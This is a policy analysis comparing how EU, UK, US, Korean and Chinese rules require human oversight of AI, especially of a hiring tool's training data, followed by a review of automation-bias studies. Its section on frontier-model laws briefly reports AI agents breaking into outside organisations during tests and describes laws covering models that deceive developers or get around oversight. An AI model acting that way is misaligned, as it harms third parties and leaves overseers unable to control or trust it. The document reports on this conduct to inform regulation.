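When a recruiter moves the applicant ranked 210th into the interview pile, the recruiter is overseeing a system in use. If the chain later adds that application to the training data with the label "invited", the decision also trains the model to rank similar people higher. Labelling is part of data curation, so in practice the override is now part of the system's development as well as oversight in use, and the recruiter may not know it.

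The legal duties stay more separate. The Act has no special rule on using overrides as training data. Article 26 still governs the recruiter's role, and it requires competence to oversee the tool but not to label data. Under Article 10, the provider of the retrained tool, either the firm or the chain, is responsible for the labels. Someone working for the provider must decide what an override means, since a recruiter may have moved an applicant up for outstanding experience or because a store manager knew the family.

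The applications that nobody read are a bigger problem. A recruiter might have time for only the top 30 of 300 applications, and pick two people from further down after a colleague mentions them. If the chain labels everyone else by the outcome, 268 applicants are labelled "not invited" although no person read their applications, which is 134 for each person the recruiter picked from further down. The model would largely learn its own earlier ranking as though people had confirmed it.

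To meet its Article 10 duty on feedback loops, the provider could train only on applications that a recruiter had opened, and ask for a short reason with each override. It could also have recruiters read ten random applications from the lower ranks of each list, so that the data included human judgments of people the model ranked low. Recruiters ought to know that their decisions help train the next version, even when they accept a ranking without checking it.

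Retraining a system on human overrides need not be a substantial modification. Schnurr writes that performance changes caused by user interactions may not count as one if the provider anticipated and assessed them.

### What the maker of a general-purpose model owes

The software firm might build its next version on a large language model. Schnurr describes a recruiting tool that sends a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt to a general-purpose system, and returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. The company that builds the tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, even if it has made no technical changes.

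The law is less clear when personnel staff use an ordinary AI office assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' experience. Schnurr warns that many employers could become providers of high-risk systems if the threshold for such uses is low.

Article 14 doesn't cover the underlying model as such, so its maker's duties come from separate rules on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

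Article 53 requires the maker of such a model to:

- keep technical documentation, including on training and testing, for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

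Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

The authorities are entitled to more detail than the builders. Under the Act's Annex XI, the documentation for authorities covers how the maker obtained and selected its data and, where applicable, how it checked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. Annex XII, which sets the minimum for builders, includes the data's type and origin and the curation methods, but not the checks for bias, which a hiring-tool firm would particularly want to know about.

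Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter has a standard form for documenting licensing, technical specifications, uses and data sets, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Makers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a firm that builds on an older model may have to wait for some of this information.

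### Duties that begin during training

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Makers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies will have these duties, but warns that hundreds of models may soon pass the threshold.

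The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what such a company should do before release. Signatories commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development. They carry out lighter evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points they define in advance. A company might run these each time its training compute doubles, or at the end of each stage of training.

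The company must also complete a full assessment, at least before release. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The chapter's suggested methods for gathering information include reviewing training data for signs of poisoning or tampering.

The company approves its own work, and the chapter doesn't make release depend on approval from the Commission's AI Office. The company also writes the criteria for acceptable risk. In its safety framework, it must describe how it allocates responsibility for assessing and reducing risks. It must also state whether input from governments or other outsiders affects decisions to proceed with development, release or use, and if so, by what process. The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office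 an unredacted copy within five business days.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not require a comparable series of checks on a model during training. The rules for general-purpose models, which contain no Article 14 duty, therefore come closer to supervising development, at least for companies that follow the Code. But the Code's checks concern the model's capabilities and large-scale harms. They could miss a mild tendency to mark down CVs with employment gaps, which might affect thousands of job applicants without looking like a systemic risk.

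### Who answers for a modified model

If the firm fine-tunes the language model, it could in principle become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Act does not directly address responsibility for fine-tuned models, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, so the European Commission issued guidelines on it. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

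If the company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields. A company that passes the threshold has duties only for its modification. The threshold does not apply to the original maker, whose later training always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

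The firm would be far below the threshold. Suppose its 50,000 applications average 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and it trains on them three times, for a total of 150 million tokens. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of that would be 5 trillion. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text a given model processes, so the firm would use about 0.003% of the threshold.

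Compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes who gets an interview. Fine-tuning on prejudiced labels could change the ranking a great deal while using little compute. The rules on high-risk systems would still apply to the firm's tool even if the fine-tuning fell below the high compute threshold. The firm would be responsible for the tool, and the original maker would remain responsible for the model.

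### Enforcement since August 2026

Model makers' duties are already enforceable, more than a year before the hiring-tool firm's. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective measures and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

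The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. Soares (2026) found in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission also pressed companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

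In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests after their AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient.

These incidents raised the question of whether the office can act on a model that is still in testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market, and that using the powers on unreleased models raises complex questions. Other lawyers point to the exclusion for research, testing and development before release. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models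 before release, but this is disputed.

The two positions may be compatible in many cases, much as the exclusion and Article 10 are. Once a model is released, the office could hold the company responsible for skipping risk assessments during training, even if the office had no power to stop that training before release.

### What the builder cannot find out

A firm that builds a hiring tool on a bought model has to meet the Act's data requirements with limited knowledge of the data. If it fine-tunes the model on 50,000 job applications it has received, Article 10 clearly covers those. It is less clear how Article 10 applies to the trillions of tokens used to train the original model. That data may contain old assumptions about who makes a good manager or why people leave work, and the firm has no general right to inspect it.

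If the firm only writes prompts and trains nothing, it is uncertain how much of Article 10 applies. For systems that don't use techniques involving the training of models, the article covers only the testing data. The firm could argue that its tool is such a system, in which case nobody would have to examine the original data for bias in hiring. An authority could answer that the tool depends on a trained model, whoever trained it. Under that reading, the firm would have to vouch for data it can't see.

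Article 53 doesn't resolve this, because it requires the model's maker to describe the training data but doesn't require the data to be representative or suitable for ranking applicants. A public summary might show that a model was trained on web pages and books, but it probably wouldn't show how those texts describe people who took five years off to care for a parent.

Article 25(4) offers a partial remedy by requiring the firm and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. This duty covers suppliers of AI models, and the exemption for free and open-source components doesn't extend to general-purpose models. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts. But Schnurr finds it unclear whether a supplier that forbids high-risk uses of its system still owes this help when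 someone builds the system into a high-risk product.

A small firm may also have little bargaining power with a company that has millions of customers. If the model's maker withholds documentation that Article 53 requires, the firm can use the AI Office's new reporting channel. The channel is less useful if the maker has supplied everything on the Annex XII list and the firm still can't tell whether anyone checked the data for bias against people with employment gaps.

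## Where have other jurisdictions drawn the line?

If the software firm sold its ranking tool in London, Los Angeles, Denver and Seoul, it would face several more laws that require a person to be involved. Most apply that requirement to the decision about an applicant. Few other rules impose a human duty as early as China's, which regulate how people label training data, or the US military's, which require senior officials to approve certain weapons before formal development begins.

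### A person in the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include online recruitment without any human intervention. An employer may still make the decision solely by automated means if this is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with safeguards, or the applicant explicitly consents. Where the employer relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

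Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, and that a token gesture isn't enough.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice widened the article's reach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating someone's credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A hiring score could count in the same way if the supermarket chain's recruiters nearly always followed it, even if a recruiter made the final click.

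The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, the extent to which the decision results from profiling. Ministers can add detail by regulation. The UK also relaxed the rule itself, so employers may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on special-category data, such as health or ethnic origin.

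California's test is the most precise. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define a tool as automated decision-making technology if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

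A recruiter with two hours for 300 applications might pass this test for the 30 at the top of the list. The recruiter does not seem to have analysed the other 270, which went unread solely because of their ranking. The employer would probably owe those 270 applicants whatever the regulations grant people who face automated decisions.

According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), these rights require a business to give notice before it collects the data, disclose on request how the technology produced its output, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. Small companies are exempt unless they handle a lot of personal data or depend on selling it for their income, but a supermarket chain would easily exceed the revenue threshold of roughly $28 million.

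The opt-out and appeal requirement has an exception for hiring technology that an employer uses solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided that the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The ranking tool may not qualify, because it predicts interview invitations rather than ability to do the job. An employer that wants to use the exception therefore has good reason to ask the firm what its labels mean.

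According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a hiring tool remains high-risk under the AI Act even with a human reviewer. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, its UK successor and the California rules, however, a decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions if a human reviewer is sufficiently involved. The recruiter's review is therefore partly a way for the employer to avoid other duties, which gives the employer an incentive to describe a quick glance as a review.

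None of these tests applies to training, because each depends on a decision about a particular person, and training involves none. The reviewer can question the score of the applicant ranked 210th but has no say over the labels used to train the system that produced it.

### California's separate rule on training

California does regulate training in another part of the same regulations. A business must conduct a risk assessment if it processes personal information that it intends to use to train technology for significant decisions. The National Law Review notes that this applies even if the business hasn't yet deployed the system. Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* gives 31 December 2027 as the deadline for the first assessments.

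Someone with authority to take part in deciding whether the processing goes ahead must review and approve the assessment, and the business must record that person's name and position. This human duty applies before release. If the firm were covered, a manager would have to approve the use of the old applications for training, after considering risks that include unlawful discrimination.

But the duty still falls short of supervising development. The manager must approve a document about privacy risks once, but doesn't have to read any applications or watch the training. A manager could sign in good faith without learning that one client's recruiters had rejected nearly everyone with an employment gap.

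### Colorado gives up most of its data rules

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI. It postponed the law's start once, then replaced the law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the 2024 Act, also requires much less documentation of data. Under the 2024 Act, developers would have had to document how they governed their training data and how they examined its sources for suitability and possible bias. The replacement requires only a description of the categories of data used for training, "to the extent known". The software firm could satisfy this by writing "past job applications and recruiters' invitation decisions".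 An employer in Denver would learn something useful about the target from that description, but nothing about the gap penalty.

The developer must also describe the tool's intended uses and known limitations, and give instructions for monitoring and human review. It must notify employers of material updates, including model changes that are likely to affect the tool's outputs in a relevant way. A retrained ranking model would often qualify. An employer that builds a tool purely for its own use isn't a developer under the law, so nobody has to write this documentation for that tool. Under the AI Act, the same employer would be both provider and deployer.

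The human oversight duty falls on the deployer and applies only after an adverse decision. An applicant rejected with the tool's help can request "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence, which here means reading the application, and have enough information to understand the main factors behind the ranking.

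The definition also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". This is stricter than the corresponding part of the AI Act, which only requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The requirement may be hard to enforce, since a reviewer who agrees with the tool after careful thought leaves the same record as one who defers to it.

Reviewing decisions only on request takes less time than checking every list. If the employer rejects 299 people and one in ten asks for a review, somebody has to read about 30 applications, which takes two hours at four minutes each. But only people who suspect a mistake will ask. A parent returning to work who doesn't know that the tool marks applicants down for employment gaps has little reason to ask, though the employer must at least explain within 30 days what part the tool played.

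Colorado's draft rules from August 2026 would also require the reviewer to be independent where feasible and prohibit them from using automated decision-making technology to help with the review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The employer would have 45 days to finish the review and would suspend the rejection in the meantime if possible. Suspension matters in hiring because a successful review does little for the applicant once someone else has the job.

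The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it at once. The AI company xAI sued over the earlier Act in April 2026. According to LawFuel, a court stay on enforcement also covers the new law and will last until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI will file that request only once the state has finished its rules. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended on 8 October. The rules were still an interim draft at the Department of Law's hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious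 and intentional violations" while companies adapted.

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 could affect development more through its liability rules than through its documentation duties. If a rejected applicant sues under the state's anti-discrimination law, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer, and the bill voids contract terms that shift either party's share to the other. A software firm whose labels caused the discrimination would therefore have to pay for its part, which gives it a financial reason to have somebody check the labels, although the bill doesn't require this.

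### South Korea's open wording

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has the broadest human oversight duty among the general AI laws. Article 34 requires companies that provide high-impact AI, or products and services using it, to take safety and reliability measures, including human management and oversight of the AI. Other required measures include a risk management plan, user protection and, as far as technically feasible, an explanation of the AI's results that covers the main criteria and an overview of the training data. The Act lists hiring among the areas where AI can be high-impact.

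Article 34 of Korea's AI law applies both to companies that develop AI and to companies that use it in their own products or services. Unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, it doesn't limit human oversight to the period of use. A Korean regulator could therefore argue that a developer should have people supervising its data curation. The opposing argument is that the duty arises when a company provides the system, and that requiring oversight of "the AI" suggests a finished system. The second reading seems more natural, but the first is easier to defend under the Korean text than under EU law.

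The draft enforcement decree of 2025 added a requirement that companies publish the name and contact details of whoever manages and supervises the high-impact AI. A named person is easier to hold to account, but publishing a name does little to show what that person can see or stop.

In practice, the Act applies much more narrowly than its wording suggests. The Ministry of Science and ICT treats human involvement in the final decision as a reason not to class a system as high-impact, which could exclude a tool that ranks job applicants if a recruiter reviews its output. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines.

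### China's rules for annotators

China regulates data annotation more directly. Article 8 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have applied since 15 August 2023, requires a provider that has data annotated during research and development to write clear, specific and workable annotation rules. The provider must also assess the quality of the annotation, spot-check its accuracy, and train and supervise the annotators.

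This is supervision of development in the ordinary sense, because people must check other people's data work as it happens. Article 19 also requires providers to cooperate with inspections by the authorities and explain the sources, scale and types of their training data and their annotation rules.

The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, set out more detailed requirements in February 2024:

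- annotators must pass an assessment before they qualify, with periodic retraining, and can lose the qualification;
- the provider must separate annotation from review, and nobody may do both within one task;
- annotators must have enough time for each task;
- reviewers must spot-check each batch of ordinary annotations, order a batch redone if it is inaccurate and discard it if it contains unlawful content;
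- at least one reviewer must approve every annotation that concerns safety.

A reviewer who can discard a batch has real control before training. The AI Act's oversight articles have no equivalent of the requirement on time. A Chinese national standard on the security of data annotation, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers annotation tools, rules, staff and verification. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, so companies don't break the law merely by departing from it. Judging whether such checks catch many faults requires evidence on data work.

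The Chinese rules cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not apply to an ordinary ranking tool, which isn't generative. They also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service. Even a ranking tool built on a language model would therefore fall outside the rules if the firm sold it only to employers for internal use.

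A spot check for accuracy also wouldn't catch the problem with the firm's labels, because they accurately record what past recruiters decided. Other articles of the measures are more relevant because they require providers to improve the quality and diversity of training data and to prevent discrimination when they select it. But like Article 10 of the AI Act, they don't assign this work to anyone in particular.

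China's measures also reflect different priorities. They require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and much of the annotation effort serves that aim. Under the same system, trained annotators and separate reviewers could check for unfair treatment of older workers or enforce political censorship. Supervising development only gives someone control over what a model learns, and the value of that control depends on what the supervisor must look for.

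### What "life cycle" means in practice

Several instruments cover an AI system's whole life cycle, which seems to include training, but they differ in whether they require any action before release.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention has the broadest wording and imposes the least concrete duty. Article 8 requires states to ensure that adequate transparency and oversight requirements are in place for "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems". Article 16 requires states to ensure that risks are assessed repeatedly and, where appropriate, that systems are tested before first use.

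The convention excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or a similar activity could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a hiring model in an office would normally be excluded. Even where the convention applies, it binds states and lets them choose how to address private companies. A state could comply by passing a law much like the AI Act, so the convention creates no specific duty of human oversight before release. It enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

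US guidance on medical devices is narrower and more practical. In December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices. These plans let manufacturers get future changes approved in advance, much as the AI Act allows changes that a provider planned in its initial assessment.

Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays and expects to retrain it on images from new scanners. In the plan, the company describes the intended changes, their risks and benefits, and its methods for collecting data, retraining and testing. It also sets performance criteria that the retrained software must meet. FDA reviewers examine the plan as part of the application to market the device. The company can then release retrained versions without a new application as long as it follows the plan.

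The FDA's reviewers judge a manufacturer's retraining methods before the retraining takes place, whereas in the EU the provider of a hiring tool usually assesses its own plan. The FDA's reviewers don't watch the retraining, and nobody at the company has to. The FDA's guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan will generally need a new submission.

Until February 2026, the FDA's general quality rules required each formal design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The current rules incorporate the international standard ISO 13485, which requires reviews to include representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, but doesn't expressly require anyone to be independent of the stage under review. If the older rule had applied to a firm building a hiring tool, someone outside the data team would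 have had to join the review of the labels.

The US Defense Department's 2023 Directive 3000.09 has the clearest requirement for a human decision before development. Its best-known requirement concerns use, and says that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development begins. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman, must approve these weapons again before the military fields them.

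These officials can stop a project at the start, when stopping is cheapest. They must verify, among other things, that the design will allow human judgment over the use of force and that there are plans for testing. The system must be tested again after later changes. The directive leaves data curation and training runs to the programme's engineers. Some weapons are exempt, including certain human-supervised systems for defending bases and ships, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

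The military procedure would be easier to apply to hiring than its origin suggests. For example, a software firm could require its chief executive and an outside adviser to approve the prediction target before the data team starts work.

### Models used only inside the company

Two American states have started to regulate how companies use AI models they haven't released, but only the most capable models. Rules that begin at release would not cover the harm a company can cause by using an unreleased model, for example to write its code or help train the next model.

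California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight mechanisms. The company must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

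In California, large frontier AI developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

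SB 53 therefore moves the point at which the law applies from release to extensive internal use, which can begin months earlier. It doesn't require a named person to approve either step, and a company may finish training before it reaches that point. Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice go further by committing to evaluations at set points during training.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, which it did in 2026. The amended Act also requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither state's law would apply to the hiring-tool firm or help an applicant its tool ranked unfairly.

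A more recent British proposal concerns control over AI in general. Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control in a speech, "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", which the UK Prime Minister's Office published in November 2026. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

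Burnham's main worry was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. This would happen during development, because a model that designs and trains its successor does so before anyone uses the successor. A compact that covered only human monitoring of finished systems would not address the danger that prompted it. No text has been agreed yet, so it is unclear whether governments would require people to approve training runs or only to be able to switch off the resulting system.

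### The instruments compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026, with the AI Act's oversight duty for comparison.

| Instrument | Stage covered | Who must act | What the human must be able to do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use, with preparation before release | Provider and deployer | Understand, override and stop the system | Binding; applies to hiring tools from December 2027 |
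| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision about a person | Organisation that decides | Change the decision after considering the relevant data | In force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Decision about a person | Organisation that decides | Be meaningfully involved, or intervene on request | In force since February 2026 |
| California rules on automated decisions | Decision about a person | Business using the tool | Interpret and analyse the output, and change the decision | Compliance from January 2027 |
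| California risk assessments | Use of personal data for training | Business processing the data | Review and approve the assessment | In force; first assessments due by end of 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | After an adverse decision; developer documentation earlier | Deployer for review, developer for documents | Read the evidence and override the decision without defaulting to the tool | Takes effect January 2027; court stay on enforcement |
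| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Provision of high-impact AI; wording not limited to use | Developers and companies using AI in their services | Manage and oversee the AI; powers not specified in the Act | In force since January 2026; grace period for fines |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Data annotation | Provider of a public service | Check samples, train and supervise annotators | In force |
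| China's GB/T 45674-2025 | Data annotation | Organisations annotating data for generative AI | Annotate under set rules and verify the results | Recommended standard |
| Council of Europe convention | Life cycle, with most research and development excluded | States | Not specified | Treaty; binds states that ratify, once it has enough ratifications |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Planned changes, including retraining | Manufacturer; FDA reviewers | Assess the methods and refuse authorisation | Guidance not binding; authorised plans are |
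| US Directive 3000.09 | Before formal development, before fielding, and use | Senior officials, commanders and operators | Refuse approval; exercise judgment over force | Binding within the department; waivers possible |
| California SB 53 | Release and internal use | Large frontier developers | Not specified; the company describes its own governance | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Release and internal use | Large frontier developers | Not specified; the company describes its own governance | Takes effect January 2027 |
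| Manchester Compact | Not settled | Governments that join | Keep control of AI; details not settled | Proposal |

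## Can people checking outputs catch faults that entered during development?

Most of these laws rely on a person who checks a finished tool's outputs, such as a recruiter reviewing a ranked list of job applicants. But the faults in the recruiter's tool arose earlier, when the software firm collected and labelled 50,000 old applications. How well the recruiter can catch them depends on the kind of fault.

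A person checking outputs can catch some faults in a single case. If recruitment software overlooks a forklift licence and ranks a qualified warehouse worker 210th, a recruiter who opens the application can see the mistake. Other faults are visible only across many cases. If the software advances 30% of men and 24% of women, a recruiter cannot see that difference by reading one application, and each rejected woman may look like an ordinary weak candidate.

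The penalty for employment gaps could be either kind. Someone checking a single list might notice it if the tool explains its rankings, but if the tool shows only scores, they couldn't tell it apart from the many other possible reasons for a low rank.

### Wrong answers in a single case

Some of the clearest experiments on single-case faults come from medicine, because a scan usually has a correct reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,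 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The radiologists had the evidence and the skill to read it, yet even the most experienced group missed more than half of these cases. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, since few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. But a lower error rate might not help, because people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

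Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with none. According to the same review, people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. A recruiter can confirm in seconds that an applicant has a forklift licence, but would struggle to confirm that the applicant should rank 210th rather than 150th.

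Explanations don't reliably help people catch biased outputs. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians often kept or worsened their own diagnosis after a language model gave a biased answer, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. However, the estimates are very imprecise. Professional training looks more promising. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast-imaging simulation in which participants with more radiology training had about 90% lower odds of automation bias. That study was small and used written descriptions instead of images.

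### When a second opinion makes things worse

A reviewer can also change correct outputs to wrong ones. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI tool is right about 90% of patients and doctors are right about 80%. Out of 1,000 patients, the tool gets 100 wrong. A doctor who corrects half of those errors helps 50 people, but she cancels that gain if she also makes 50 of the 900 correct answers wrong, which is under 6% of them. Staying below that rate is difficult for a doctor who is wrong about 20% of patients on her own.

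In-Mind cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen on criminal risk scores as evidence that overseers can introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI working together did no better than whichever of the two was better alone.

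This result is evidence against human review as a way to raise accuracy, but weaker evidence against it as a safeguard. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent harm, and a reviewer could lower average accuracy slightly while preventing the few errors that would do the most damage, a trade-off most people would accept for an insulin pump.

Later work suggests that results also vary with whether people can learn from outcomes, which the average doesn't show. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed 74 studies from what appears to be the same meta-analysis. Most of them never told participants how their decisions had turned out. People and AI together tended to beat the better of the two when participants got both this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, but tended to do worse when they got explanations without feedback.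 Because this compares different studies, it can't establish that feedback caused the improvement, but people probably need to see outcomes to learn when to trust a tool.

Recruiters have little chance to learn this way. A chain may find out within a year whether the people it hired were good at the job, but it hardly ever learns how the people it rejected would have done. A recruiter who wrongly accepts a low ranking therefore gets no sign of the mistake.

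### Biased recommendations in hiring

Recent hiring experiments have tested the harder kind of fault, in which a tool favours one group. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) recruited 528 people online in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations. Each list had two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates, all similarly qualified, plus one clearly unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to choose three of the five. They did this once without AI and three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

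Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates without AI, but largely reproduced the bias when given biased recommendations. For well-paid jobs, a moderately biased AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. When the AI recommended only white candidates, participants favoured them 90% of the time, and they favoured non-white candidates about as strongly when it recommended only those. In some conditions, even people who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards them.

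The moderate level of bias came from tests of three real language models, which makes the result more relevant. But the design made it easy to follow the AI. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the AI's advice as a tie-breaker without giving up quality. Each participant also saw only one moderately biased list, so nobody could have recognised a pattern. Most participants had little or no hiring experience. A professional with more time might do better, though the experiment can't show by how much.

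People with less than a minute per CV miss some visible faults. Participants picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 lists (15%), and Wilson and colleagues excluded those lists as failures of attention. The AI never recommended this candidate, so trusting it too much didn't cause these errors.

In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or played a game about repaying a loan. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

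One group of professionals decided without a model's advice. A second group received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third received advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, with plus signs for being male and minus signs for being female.

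The professionals followed the two models equally often. When they decided alone, they somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model turned it into discrimination against women. The fair model did not remove the nationality bias.

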